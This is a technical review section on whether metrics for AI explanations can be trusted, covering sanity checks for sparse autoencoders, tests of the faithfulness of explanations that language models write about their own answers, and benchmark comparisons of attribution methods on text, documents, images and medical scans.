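Interpretability measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5. Probing tests whether one feature tracks a known concept, such as positive sentiment. The evaluator picks the feature whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a simple classifier on it alone. Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's answers as intended. For example, the evaluator replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target and how well it preserves everything else.

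### Language models with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers). The transformers came from Pythia, a family of open research models.

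They trained SAEs on the activity of each normal model and of three randomised versions. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. A negative control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

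For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features. It then used the labels to judge which marked tokens in a set of passages were marked correctly. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

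The labels for the random models were often correct. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "papers", whether the passage was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents, and its label identified that word. A random network still receives the same embedding for "papers" each time, and multiplying it by random weights doesn't erase the word's identity. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might be accurately describing this simple processing, but a high score isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

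The trained and randomised models did differ on another measure, the entropy of each feature's activity over distinct tokens, which Heap and colleagues also calculated. This entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as the activity spreads over more. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it tended to stay lower. Entropy is not enough on its own, because the negative control also had high entropy even though its features had no consistent meaning. But some features in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and accurate labels, and Heap and colleagues identify this combination as what distinguished the trained model.

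Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more favourable results. In one, label scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. In the other, SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be as rare as most words.

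### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. Before randomising anything, they tested SAEs on artificial activity with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over many inputs. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

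In the simpler setting, where all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions available in 100 dimensions, an SAE can approximate an example by combining 20 wrong ones.

In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is largely because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data without representing the rare features. But rare features may matter most to a user. A bank, for instance, would care more about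 a feature for an unusual type of fraud than about one for commas.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token.

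| Version of the SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best handicapped version on each score: 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability. No single handicapped version did this well on all three. The one with the best probing score was among the worst at editing, and only about 30% of the features in the random-encoder version had interpretability scores above 0.7. In tests with three training runs per version, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction,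 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The scores can therefore often detect a difference, but the difference is small given how much of the handicapped SAEs was random.

Directions kept near their random start can also align partly with real concepts, so this version is not a purely meaningless comparison. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular concept. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with that concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the encoder had no such constraint. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the similarity with a concept to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are modest, so the main finding holds.

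Probing scores can be high by chance. With 73,728 features to choose from, the evaluator will probably find one that happens to track sentiment, even if no feature represents it. The editing score averages how well an edit changes its target and how well it leaves the rest alone, so an edit with no effect at all would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, probably because none of the edits worked well. One handicapped SAE on Llama-3-8B reproduced none of the variation in the model's activity and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one.

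Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticising the metrics, not SAEs in general. TopK's 99.9% shows that an SAE can find the right features under favourable conditions. TopK also performed best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. On real activity, handicapped TopK SAEs scored close to the fully trained one, and the researchers infer that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data. That inference is weak, because if the usual scores cannot detect whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

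### Scores that separate trained from random

Some metrics do pass a control test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features with concepts that people have marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. Its matching score selects up to three features for each concept and uses the F1 score to measure how well the activation of at least one of them agrees with the human annotations.

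A second metric tests whether the selected features respond to the concept itself or to something that tends to occur with it. An image generator edits a photograph so that one attribute changes, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and the evaluator checks which features switch on or off:

score = (average change in features for the added attribute) − (average change in features for the removed attribute)

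If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. If the edit changes none of these features, the score is 0.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activity. Both of their metrics were clearly lower for the two controls, and the score based on edited images fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics did worse. One hardly changed for the controls, another changed on only one of the two datasets, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

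This control is easier to pass than those of Korznikov and colleagues, whose handicapped SAEs could still learn with their remaining parts. The SAEs in this study were also much smaller, with 128 to 4,096 features, and were used to explain two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, so the study does not establish that the metrics would work as well on text. The metrics also depend on annotations, so they cannot assess a feature for a concept that nobody has annotated. A bank could use them to check for a feature that represents a known type of fraud, but not to assess features for types it has not yet discovered.

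Further evidence for SAEs comes from *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), which replaces the activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the rest of the language model as usual. The paper then derives an upper limit on the original model's prediction error from the error of the altered model, the difference that the reconstruction makes, and how often a new text needs features absent from an earlier sample. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, this limit was lower than the error of guessing every token with equal probability. This is a weak test, but it shows that the reconstruction keeps some of the information the model needs. The paper leaves open whether single features mean anything, and the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues show why this is a separate question.

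### Rewording the input

If two sentences mean the same, one might expect an SAE to give similar explanations for both. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five open models with between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of features in both lists / number of features in either list

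Two top-20 lists that share ten features contain 30 different features between them, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33. Identical lists score 1.

They used three levels of rewording. A minor rewording replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before a chosen target word, and a major one has a language model rephrase the sentence. Besides SAEs, they tested transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce what one part of a layer computes. The table gives the average index over all layers.

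| Model | Explained with | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
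| Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.78 corresponds to about 17 or 18 shared features out of 20, one of 0.37 to about 11, and one of 0.13 to fewer than five. The transcoder is more stable on GPT-2, and the SAE is more stable on Gemma 2 2B.

These figures come from a search for the worst case, not from ordinary rewordings. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activity under the various rewordings and took the range of values for each number. An optimiser then searched within these ranges for the combination that most reduced the overlap. This combination can mix extreme values from different rewordings, so it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The overlap for the rewordings themselves could be considerably higher. The figures are more relevant to someone worried about deliberate manipulation than to an analyst reading ordinary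 messages.

A low overlap can also occur without an error in the SAE. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the minor rewordings. In those cases the model was processing the two sentences differently, so a faithful explanation should change too. In the other 79% the prediction stayed the same, but the model may have reached it in a different way, so a changed list of features doesn't prove an error there either. A more informative test would measure the overlap for actual rewordings and report it separately for those that left the model's predictions nearly unchanged.

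Another result suggests that the model is partly responsible. Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to stay accurate throughout these ranges of activity. This lowered their proven upper bound on the reconstruction error by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived every change within the ranges. They attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to rewording.

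### Explanations that models write

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply may be plausible but unfaithful, since a model trained on text can produce a sensible reason whether or not it used that reason.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, evaluators can check such replies with a form of removal test. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to classify short texts and then name the most important word. They replaced that word with a placeholder and asked for the classification again in a fresh session. An explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed. On a sentiment task, 12% of the smaller model's explanations passed, and 30% passed after the model was trained on explanations constructed to pass the test.

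A perfect explainer would not score 100% on this test. Doi and colleagues built the training explanations by removing each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. For the smaller model, even these explanations passed only 34% of the time. As in other removal tests, this is likely because the text contains redundant words. Removing "terrible" from "terrible, useless service" still leaves "useless". The training examples and the test also both rely on removing words, so part of the improvement may be specific to this test.

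Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven metrics for written explanations by creating cases with a known answer. They prepared two edited versions of a model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good metric, applied to the first version, should score this explanation above "she is a lawyer". The study calls the share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly its diagnosticity:

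diagnosticity = number of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / number of pairs

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on two of the four tasks. Random guessing would score 0.5. Some metrics apply to an explanation written after the answer and others to reasoning written before it. CC-SHAP, which compares SHAP values for the answer with those for the explanation, applies to both.

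| Metric | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | It mentions an inserted word that changes the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | It helps another model predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| CC-SHAP, after answer | The same input words drive answer and explanation | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 |
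| CC-SHAP, before answer | The same input words drive answer and reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots affects the answer | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserting errors affects the answer | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
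| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning does not affect the answer | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

No metric was significantly better than chance (0.5) on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, five of them significantly, but never higher than 0.609. On a task that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance. Validating the filler-token metric on Qwen would not have revealed its failure on Gemma. It ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma, where reversing its rankings would have worked better.

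The scores near zero come mostly from ties, which the study counts as failures. The first two metrics give only yes-or-no results, so both explanations in a pair usually get the same one. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler-token metric into a yes-or-no test, its score on the fact-checking task with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Such metrics are limited because they rarely distinguish between two explanations, but they don't systematically favour the unfaithful one.

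The test also depends on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting false facts in the prompt, and they wrote an explanation for each edited model that stated its edited fact. To check the edits, they measured whether the explanation written for an edited model had lower perplexity under that model than the other explanation did. It nearly always had lower perplexity on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task with analogies between capitals and countries. CC-SHAP's best results, 0.898 and 0.939 with Gemma, come from that analogy task, so they may be weak evidence for the method.

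The best fact-checking scores also fell sharply when the researchers edited Qwen by changing its weights instead of its prompt. Early answering dropped from 0.752 to 0.484 and filler tokens from 0.824 to 0.459. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores and conclude that the choice of editing method makes little difference. But almost all of that agreement comes from the two yes-or-no metrics, which score near zero with either method. Among the other six rows, the correlation is about −0.4.

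### What is unknown for the largest models

Most of these experiments used small models. The random-weight test used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the tests of SAEs with random parts used models of about 2 and 8 billion, and the rewording tests used models of up to 2.6 billion. Zaman and Srivastava used the largest models, testing four of their seven metrics on Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They left out CC-SHAP because it was too slow. Diagnosticity showed no consistent trend with size. The paraphrasing metric, for example, did better in larger models on fact checking but worse on analogies.

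Developers have trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but the control experiments cannot show whether a random control would score as close to a trained SAE on those models. A larger model may contain more abstract features that a random network could not imitate, which would widen the gap. In the Pythia family, however, the gap in label scores narrowed as the models grew.

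The access needed to run the missing tests depends on the type of explanation. Random-weight and frozen-SAE controls require access to a model's weights or internal activity, and for closed models usually only the developer has this. An outsider can test written explanations by putting false facts in a prompt, although the graded versions of the metrics also need the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. A bank that rents a closed model could therefore check some of the model's written explanations, but would have to rely on the developer for any controls on its SAE features.

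## Comparisons of metrics across data types, tasks and models

A bank that wants to explain its fraud model cannot repeat every published experiment, so it needs to know which results carry over to its own data. To collect evidence on this, researchers run many explanation methods on the same real models, score the explanations with many metrics, and check whether the metrics rank the methods in the same order. They can then repeat the comparison on other data, tasks and models. The comparison does not require a known correct explanation, so it works on real models, but agreement between metrics is only indirect evidence that the metrics are right.

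### Measuring agreement

These studies usually compare rankings because raw scores have different scales. The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of method i, n is the number of methods and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n·(n² − 1))

Suppose one metric ranks four methods 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Every rank differs by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The metrics disagree about which method is best, even though this value seems to show fairly good agreement. It is also weak evidence of agreement, because a random order of four methods has a 5 in 24 chance of giving 0.6 or more.

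Researchers can also check whether a single metric ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A metric with an alpha near 0 ranks the methods almost at random on each image, so its average ranking is little help in predicting how it will rank them on the next image.

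### Two early comparisons

In one of the first comparisons on tabular data, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) at the bank Capital One trained a linear model and a small neural network on each of five datasets, including credit records and emails. They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP, a faster Shapley approximation for neural networks. Each method used four kinds of reference data: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, examples from the opposite class, and the nearest examples. The comparison also included random numbers as a control and, for the linear models, the true contributions.

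The comparison covers three metrics. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds random noise to the k highest-ranked features and averages the change in the model's output. The ablation score perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the decline in the model's performance. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with those of the other sets, and gives the best score to the set most similar to the rest.

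The study found little agreement between the rankings. In a test with a known order, only the ablation score worsened steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the correct explanations among the rows of the data. PGI also depended heavily on its settings. On the email data, which has 57 features, one kind of reference data ranked first for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. With one type of noise, PGI ranked random numbers above Integrated Gradients with median reference values.

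The paper's list of the three best explanations for each dataset shows much more agreement than its conclusion suggests. PGI and the ablation score ranked the same three highest, in the same order, on all five datasets, so they must have differed mainly lower in the rankings. Bottleneck distance gave different results, but it never measures how the output responds to a change in the input. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it will probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates are poor.

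*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces a much larger benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. Each data type has three datasets and three network architectures. Excluding methods that do not suit a given architecture or data type leaves 7,560 combinations.

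For each explanation method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks under different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, they usually were for KernelSHAP, Deep SHAP and Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over many reference inputs. For four other methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the ranks were significantly closer in only about 27% of cases. Chance alone would produce 10% at their significance level, and a non-significant result from a handful of metrics does not prove that the metrics disagree. However, a method that combines attention weights with LRP ranked first of 17 on Pixel-Flipping and ROAD but 16th on Faithfulness Correlation. Metrics can also agree that a method is bad, as most faithfulness metrics did in placing KernelSHAP near the bottom.

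Within one data type, the rankings of methods changed little between datasets and architectures. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family. Hesse and colleagues also found a sharp drop in Grad-CAM's score between networks in their tests with artificial birds. The rankings changed a great deal between data types, as they did in the synthetic tests of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. LIME's median rank across the faithfulness metrics was 16th of 17 on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds.

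### Adapting metrics to documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much work it takes to move metrics to a new domain. It tests 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics on four models that process scanned documents, using eight datasets and three tasks. The tasks are sorting documents into types, such as letters and budgets; labeling each word on a form or receipt, for example as a date or a total; and answering a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in the text. BERT and RoBERTa use the words and their order, LiLT adds each word's location on the page, and LayoutLMv3 also uses the page image.

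The researchers first had to decide what counts as a feature. These models represent each token by 768 numbers for its text and as many again for its position and its location, and the image adds about 150,000 pixel values. They grouped the numbers by word and the pixels into patches of 16 by 16, then added up the attributions in each group. To stop groups from seeming important just for being large, they scaled each total down in proportion to the group's size. For example, they divided the total for a three-token word by three.

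This scaling can make a correct explanation look wrong. If removing a three-token word lowers the output by 0.3 and the explanation gives the word a score of 0.3, scaling changes the word's score to 0.1. Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the attributions of a random group of features add up to the change in output when those features are removed, would then record an error.

Each kind of input also needs its own replacement value. For text, the candidates included the model's padding symbol, its mask symbol and a list of zeros. For the image, they were an average picture and random pixels. Saifullah and colleagues tried every combination of candidates, replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the groups, and measured the model's performance on the altered documents. They repeated this three times and calculated for each candidate

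sensitivity = average performance over all combinations with this candidate − original performance

For example, suppose a model classifies 94% of documents correctly. With the mask symbol for text, its accuracy is 80% when the image patches are average and 72% when they are random. With the padding symbol, it is 70% and 62%. The mask symbol averages 76%, a loss of 18 points, and the padding symbol averages 66%, a loss of 28. The procedure chooses the mask symbol. (These figures are invented, but for LayoutLMv3 the mask symbol and the average picture did disturb the model least.)

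The procedure relies on the assumption that all candidates remove the same amount of information. If they do, any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the altered input, the out-of-distribution problem. But a blurred patch might preserve accuracy because it leaves much of the picture visible, and the procedure would then favour it for the wrong reason.

Some metrics also become slow when a model makes many predictions per document. In the word-labelling task, each word's prediction needs its own explanation, which came to 179 explanations per document on one dataset of forms. A metric that removes random groups can use the same altered document to test all of these explanations, because the model relabels every word each time. A metric that removes groups in order of importance needs separate altered documents for each explanation, because the order differs.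 At the average speeds in the study, checking 179 explanations takes about two seconds with random removal and seven minutes with ordered removal.

### Agreement and failure in DocXEval

The table shows how the nine main faithfulness metrics compared across all tasks, datasets and models.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with the other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Average fall in output when the most important groups disappear first | Strong with several |
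| ABPC | Gap between removing the least and the most important groups first | Strong with several |
| Sufficiency | Recovery of the output when the most important groups return first | Strong with several |
| Faithfulness Estimation | Match between each attribution and the effect of removing that group alone | Strong with several |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlation between attributions and output changes for random sets of groups | Strong with several |
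| Sensitivity-N | Squared difference between attributions and output changes for random sets | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Match between the size of attributions and the size of their effects | Weak, only with Faithfulness Estimation |
| Monotonicity | Whether the output rises at every step as groups return, least important first | None |
| Infidelity | Squared difference between predicted and actual changes after adding noise | None |

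Monotonicity failed because it scores each explanation only 0 or 1. The evaluator starts with a blank document, restores the groups from least to most important, and gives a 1 only if the model's output never falls. Saifullah and colleagues restored 1% of the groups at a time, which takes about 100 steps, and a tiny dip at any step gives a 0. Even if each step independently had a 99% chance of avoiding a dip, only 37% of explanations would pass, and at 95% per step, fewer than 1% would. Most explanations therefore scored 0, and nearly all the methods were statistically tied.

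Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two that use attention weights. This would happen if the explanations predicted far smaller changes in output than actually occurred. The score would then consist almost entirely of the squared change in output, which is the same for every method. This result applies only to the version of infidelity that adds random noise to the inputs. Sensitivity-N, a form of infidelity that replaces whole groups of inputs instead, agreed moderately with the other metrics.

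Many differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant. Occlusion, raw attention weights and Integrated Gradients did best overall, and Saifullah and colleagues recommend occlusion. Occlusion leads on faithfulness partly because it replaces groups of features with the same values that most of the metrics use. Feature ablation has an even clearer advantage on Faithfulness Estimation, because it removes one group at a time and the metric repeats almost the same calculation.

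The three leading methods also produced conflicting explanations of the same model. For LayoutLMv3 on a large set of scanned business documents, the page image accounted for 18% of the top tenth of features with Integrated Gradients, 59% with occlusion and 83% with raw attention. A user's conclusion about whether the model relies mainly on the text or the page image would therefore depend on which of the three they chose.

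### A new ranking for cancer scans

In April 2026, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues followed LATEC's procedure on a medical task in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*. They trained one network on scans from 488 patients to predict how soon cancer would return or the patient would die, and explained its predictions for another 163 patients. They ranked 13 methods with 24 metrics, six of which measure plausibility by comparing the explanation with the tumour's location. The table gives average ranks for five of the methods, where 1 is best and 13 is worst.

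| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradients | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

Ma and colleagues favour Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which rank in the top three on everything except robustness, their term for stability. Klein and colleagues had recommended Expected Gradients as a first choice for its high faithfulness and robustness, but in Ma and colleagues' evaluation it did well mainly on robustness.

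The conflict may be smaller than it looks. In LATEC's results for medical volumes, three of the eleven faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods identically. From third to sixteenth place, this ranking almost exactly matches the order in which the paper lists the methods. Tied scores would produce this pattern if ties were sorted by list order. Without those three metrics, DeepLIFT has the best average faithfulness rank on volumes (5.0), just ahead of Expected Gradients (5.5).

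The cancer ranking is itself uncertain. Each method's rank varied across faithfulness metrics with a standard deviation of 3.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.7 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13. The plausibility results are also in doubt because the network's input, an average of two scans and a map of the tumour's outline, already marked the tumour. The three methods with the best plausibility ranks, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT, all multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference, so their explanations may partly copy the outline.

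### Stability depends on the model and the method

Developers sometimes describe a model's explanations as stable after testing only one explanation method. Elangovan and Ting argued in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026) that such a claim is meaningless unless it names the method, just as a claim of statistical significance has to name the test.

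Their evidence comes from three networks that classify chest X-rays almost equally well. They compared each network's explanation maps before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. The main measure was overlap, the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. They also calculated the correlation between the two maps. The explanation methods were LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both variants of Grad-CAM.

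| Explanation method | Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both methods, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5, so the order is not completely reversed, although the paper says it is.

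The choice of metric changes the ranking even more. With either explanation method, correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to overlap, with ResNet50V2 as the most stable. This may be partly because two maps that both highlight most of the picture overlap heavily even if their brightest points are far apart. A claim about stability should therefore also name the metric.

Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that developers could choose the method best suited to their network. They reply that there is no accepted way to match methods to networks. They accept a second objection, that methods should be expected to disagree because they measure different things, and conclude that one method cannot support a general claim. They want researchers to report at least two different methods, and medical device makers to name the method in their applications to regulators.

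Their data support the narrower claim that conclusions about stability can depend on the method, but they cover only two closely related methods and three convolutional networks. Fine-tuning also changed the networks, so explanations may have needed to change to remain faithful.

### Why results fail to carry over

A change in the units of the input can undermine both metrics and methods. LATEC's complexity metrics count every pixel separately, so they rate a compact bright patch as more complex than a few scattered dots. Klein and colleagues think this may work for small images but not for large ones, where people would find the patch easier to understand. KernelSHAP has a different problem with large inputs. In DocXEval, it fitted one weight per group to 200 altered copies of a document, but a document can have many hundreds of groups, and 200 observations cannot determine that many weights.

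*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) explains predictions in terms of whole columns of linked database tables. On some tasks, a method that removes one column at a time ranked the columns similarly to a Shapley method but had a noticeably lower error on a sufficiency metric. The study recommends comparing the rankings as well as their fidelity scores.

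Replacement values also have to change with the type of data, since a mask symbol has no equivalent in a photograph or a table of payments. Results also depend on the reference data that some explanation methods need. Under Barr and colleagues' ablation score, explanations that used the opposite class as a reference took 11 of the 15 top-three places, and those that used medians took none. A bank that copied only the name of the top-ranked method could easily miss the choice of reference data that made it rank highly.

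Many metrics assume that a higher output means more support for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis of faithfulness to such outputs. A cancer model that returns a risk score doesn't fit this assumption. For a low-risk patient, the evaluator has to decide whether removing an important feature should raise the score or lower it. Written explanations fit the assumption even less well. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics for explanations written by four language models. On one set of questions, the metrics disagreed in 48% of cases on average, about as often as two unrelated metrics would if each passed half of the explanations.

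An explanation method can change when it is applied to a new architecture. Klein and colleagues had to use different LRP propagation rules for convolutional networks and transformers, so "LRP" referred to two different procedures. Raw attention can assign importance only to inputs that a model represents as separate tokens. These are text and image patches in LayoutLMv3, but text and location in LiLT. Part of the difference between the two models' explanations therefore comes from which inputs raw attention can score in each model.

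These causes are hard to separate in published results because studies usually differ in several ways. The cancer study differed from LATEC in its data, network, type of output and set of metrics. A bank could learn more by keeping its model and payments fixed, changing only the replacement value, then only the grouping of features, and checking which change alters the ranking of the methods.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

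Metrics can agree because they calculate nearly the same thing. Let M be the average output while an evaluator removes the most important features first, and L the average while removing the least important first. In DocXEval,

AOPC = f(x) − M

ABPC = L − M

Restoring the most important features first to a blank document produces the same altered documents as removing the least important features first, in reverse order. Sufficiency therefore depends on L, the model's average output when the least important features are removed first. If sufficiency is the average shortfall, f(x) − L, then ABPC (L − M) equals AOPC (f(x) − M) minus sufficiency, where M is the average output when the most important features are removed first. For example, if f(x) = 0.9, M = 0.4 and L = 0.7, then AOPC is 0.5, ABPC is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.2. The strong correlations among these metrics are therefore partly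 a result of how they are calculated.

Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups instead, so its agreement with AOPC is more informative. But both metrics use the same groups and replacement values, so if the mask symbol itself disrupts the model's output, it could distort both scores in the same direction. Metrics that share an error can still agree closely. LATEC's three complexity metrics hardly ever disagreed, but Klein and colleagues doubt their rankings because all three ignore where the pixels are.

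Agreement between metrics also depends on how different the compared methods are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found an average rank correlation between metrics of 0.44 across very different SAE designs, but 0.08 across close variants of one design. The 13 methods in DocXEval come from several families, so a bank choosing between two versions of SHAP should not expect as much agreement between metrics as in DocXEval.

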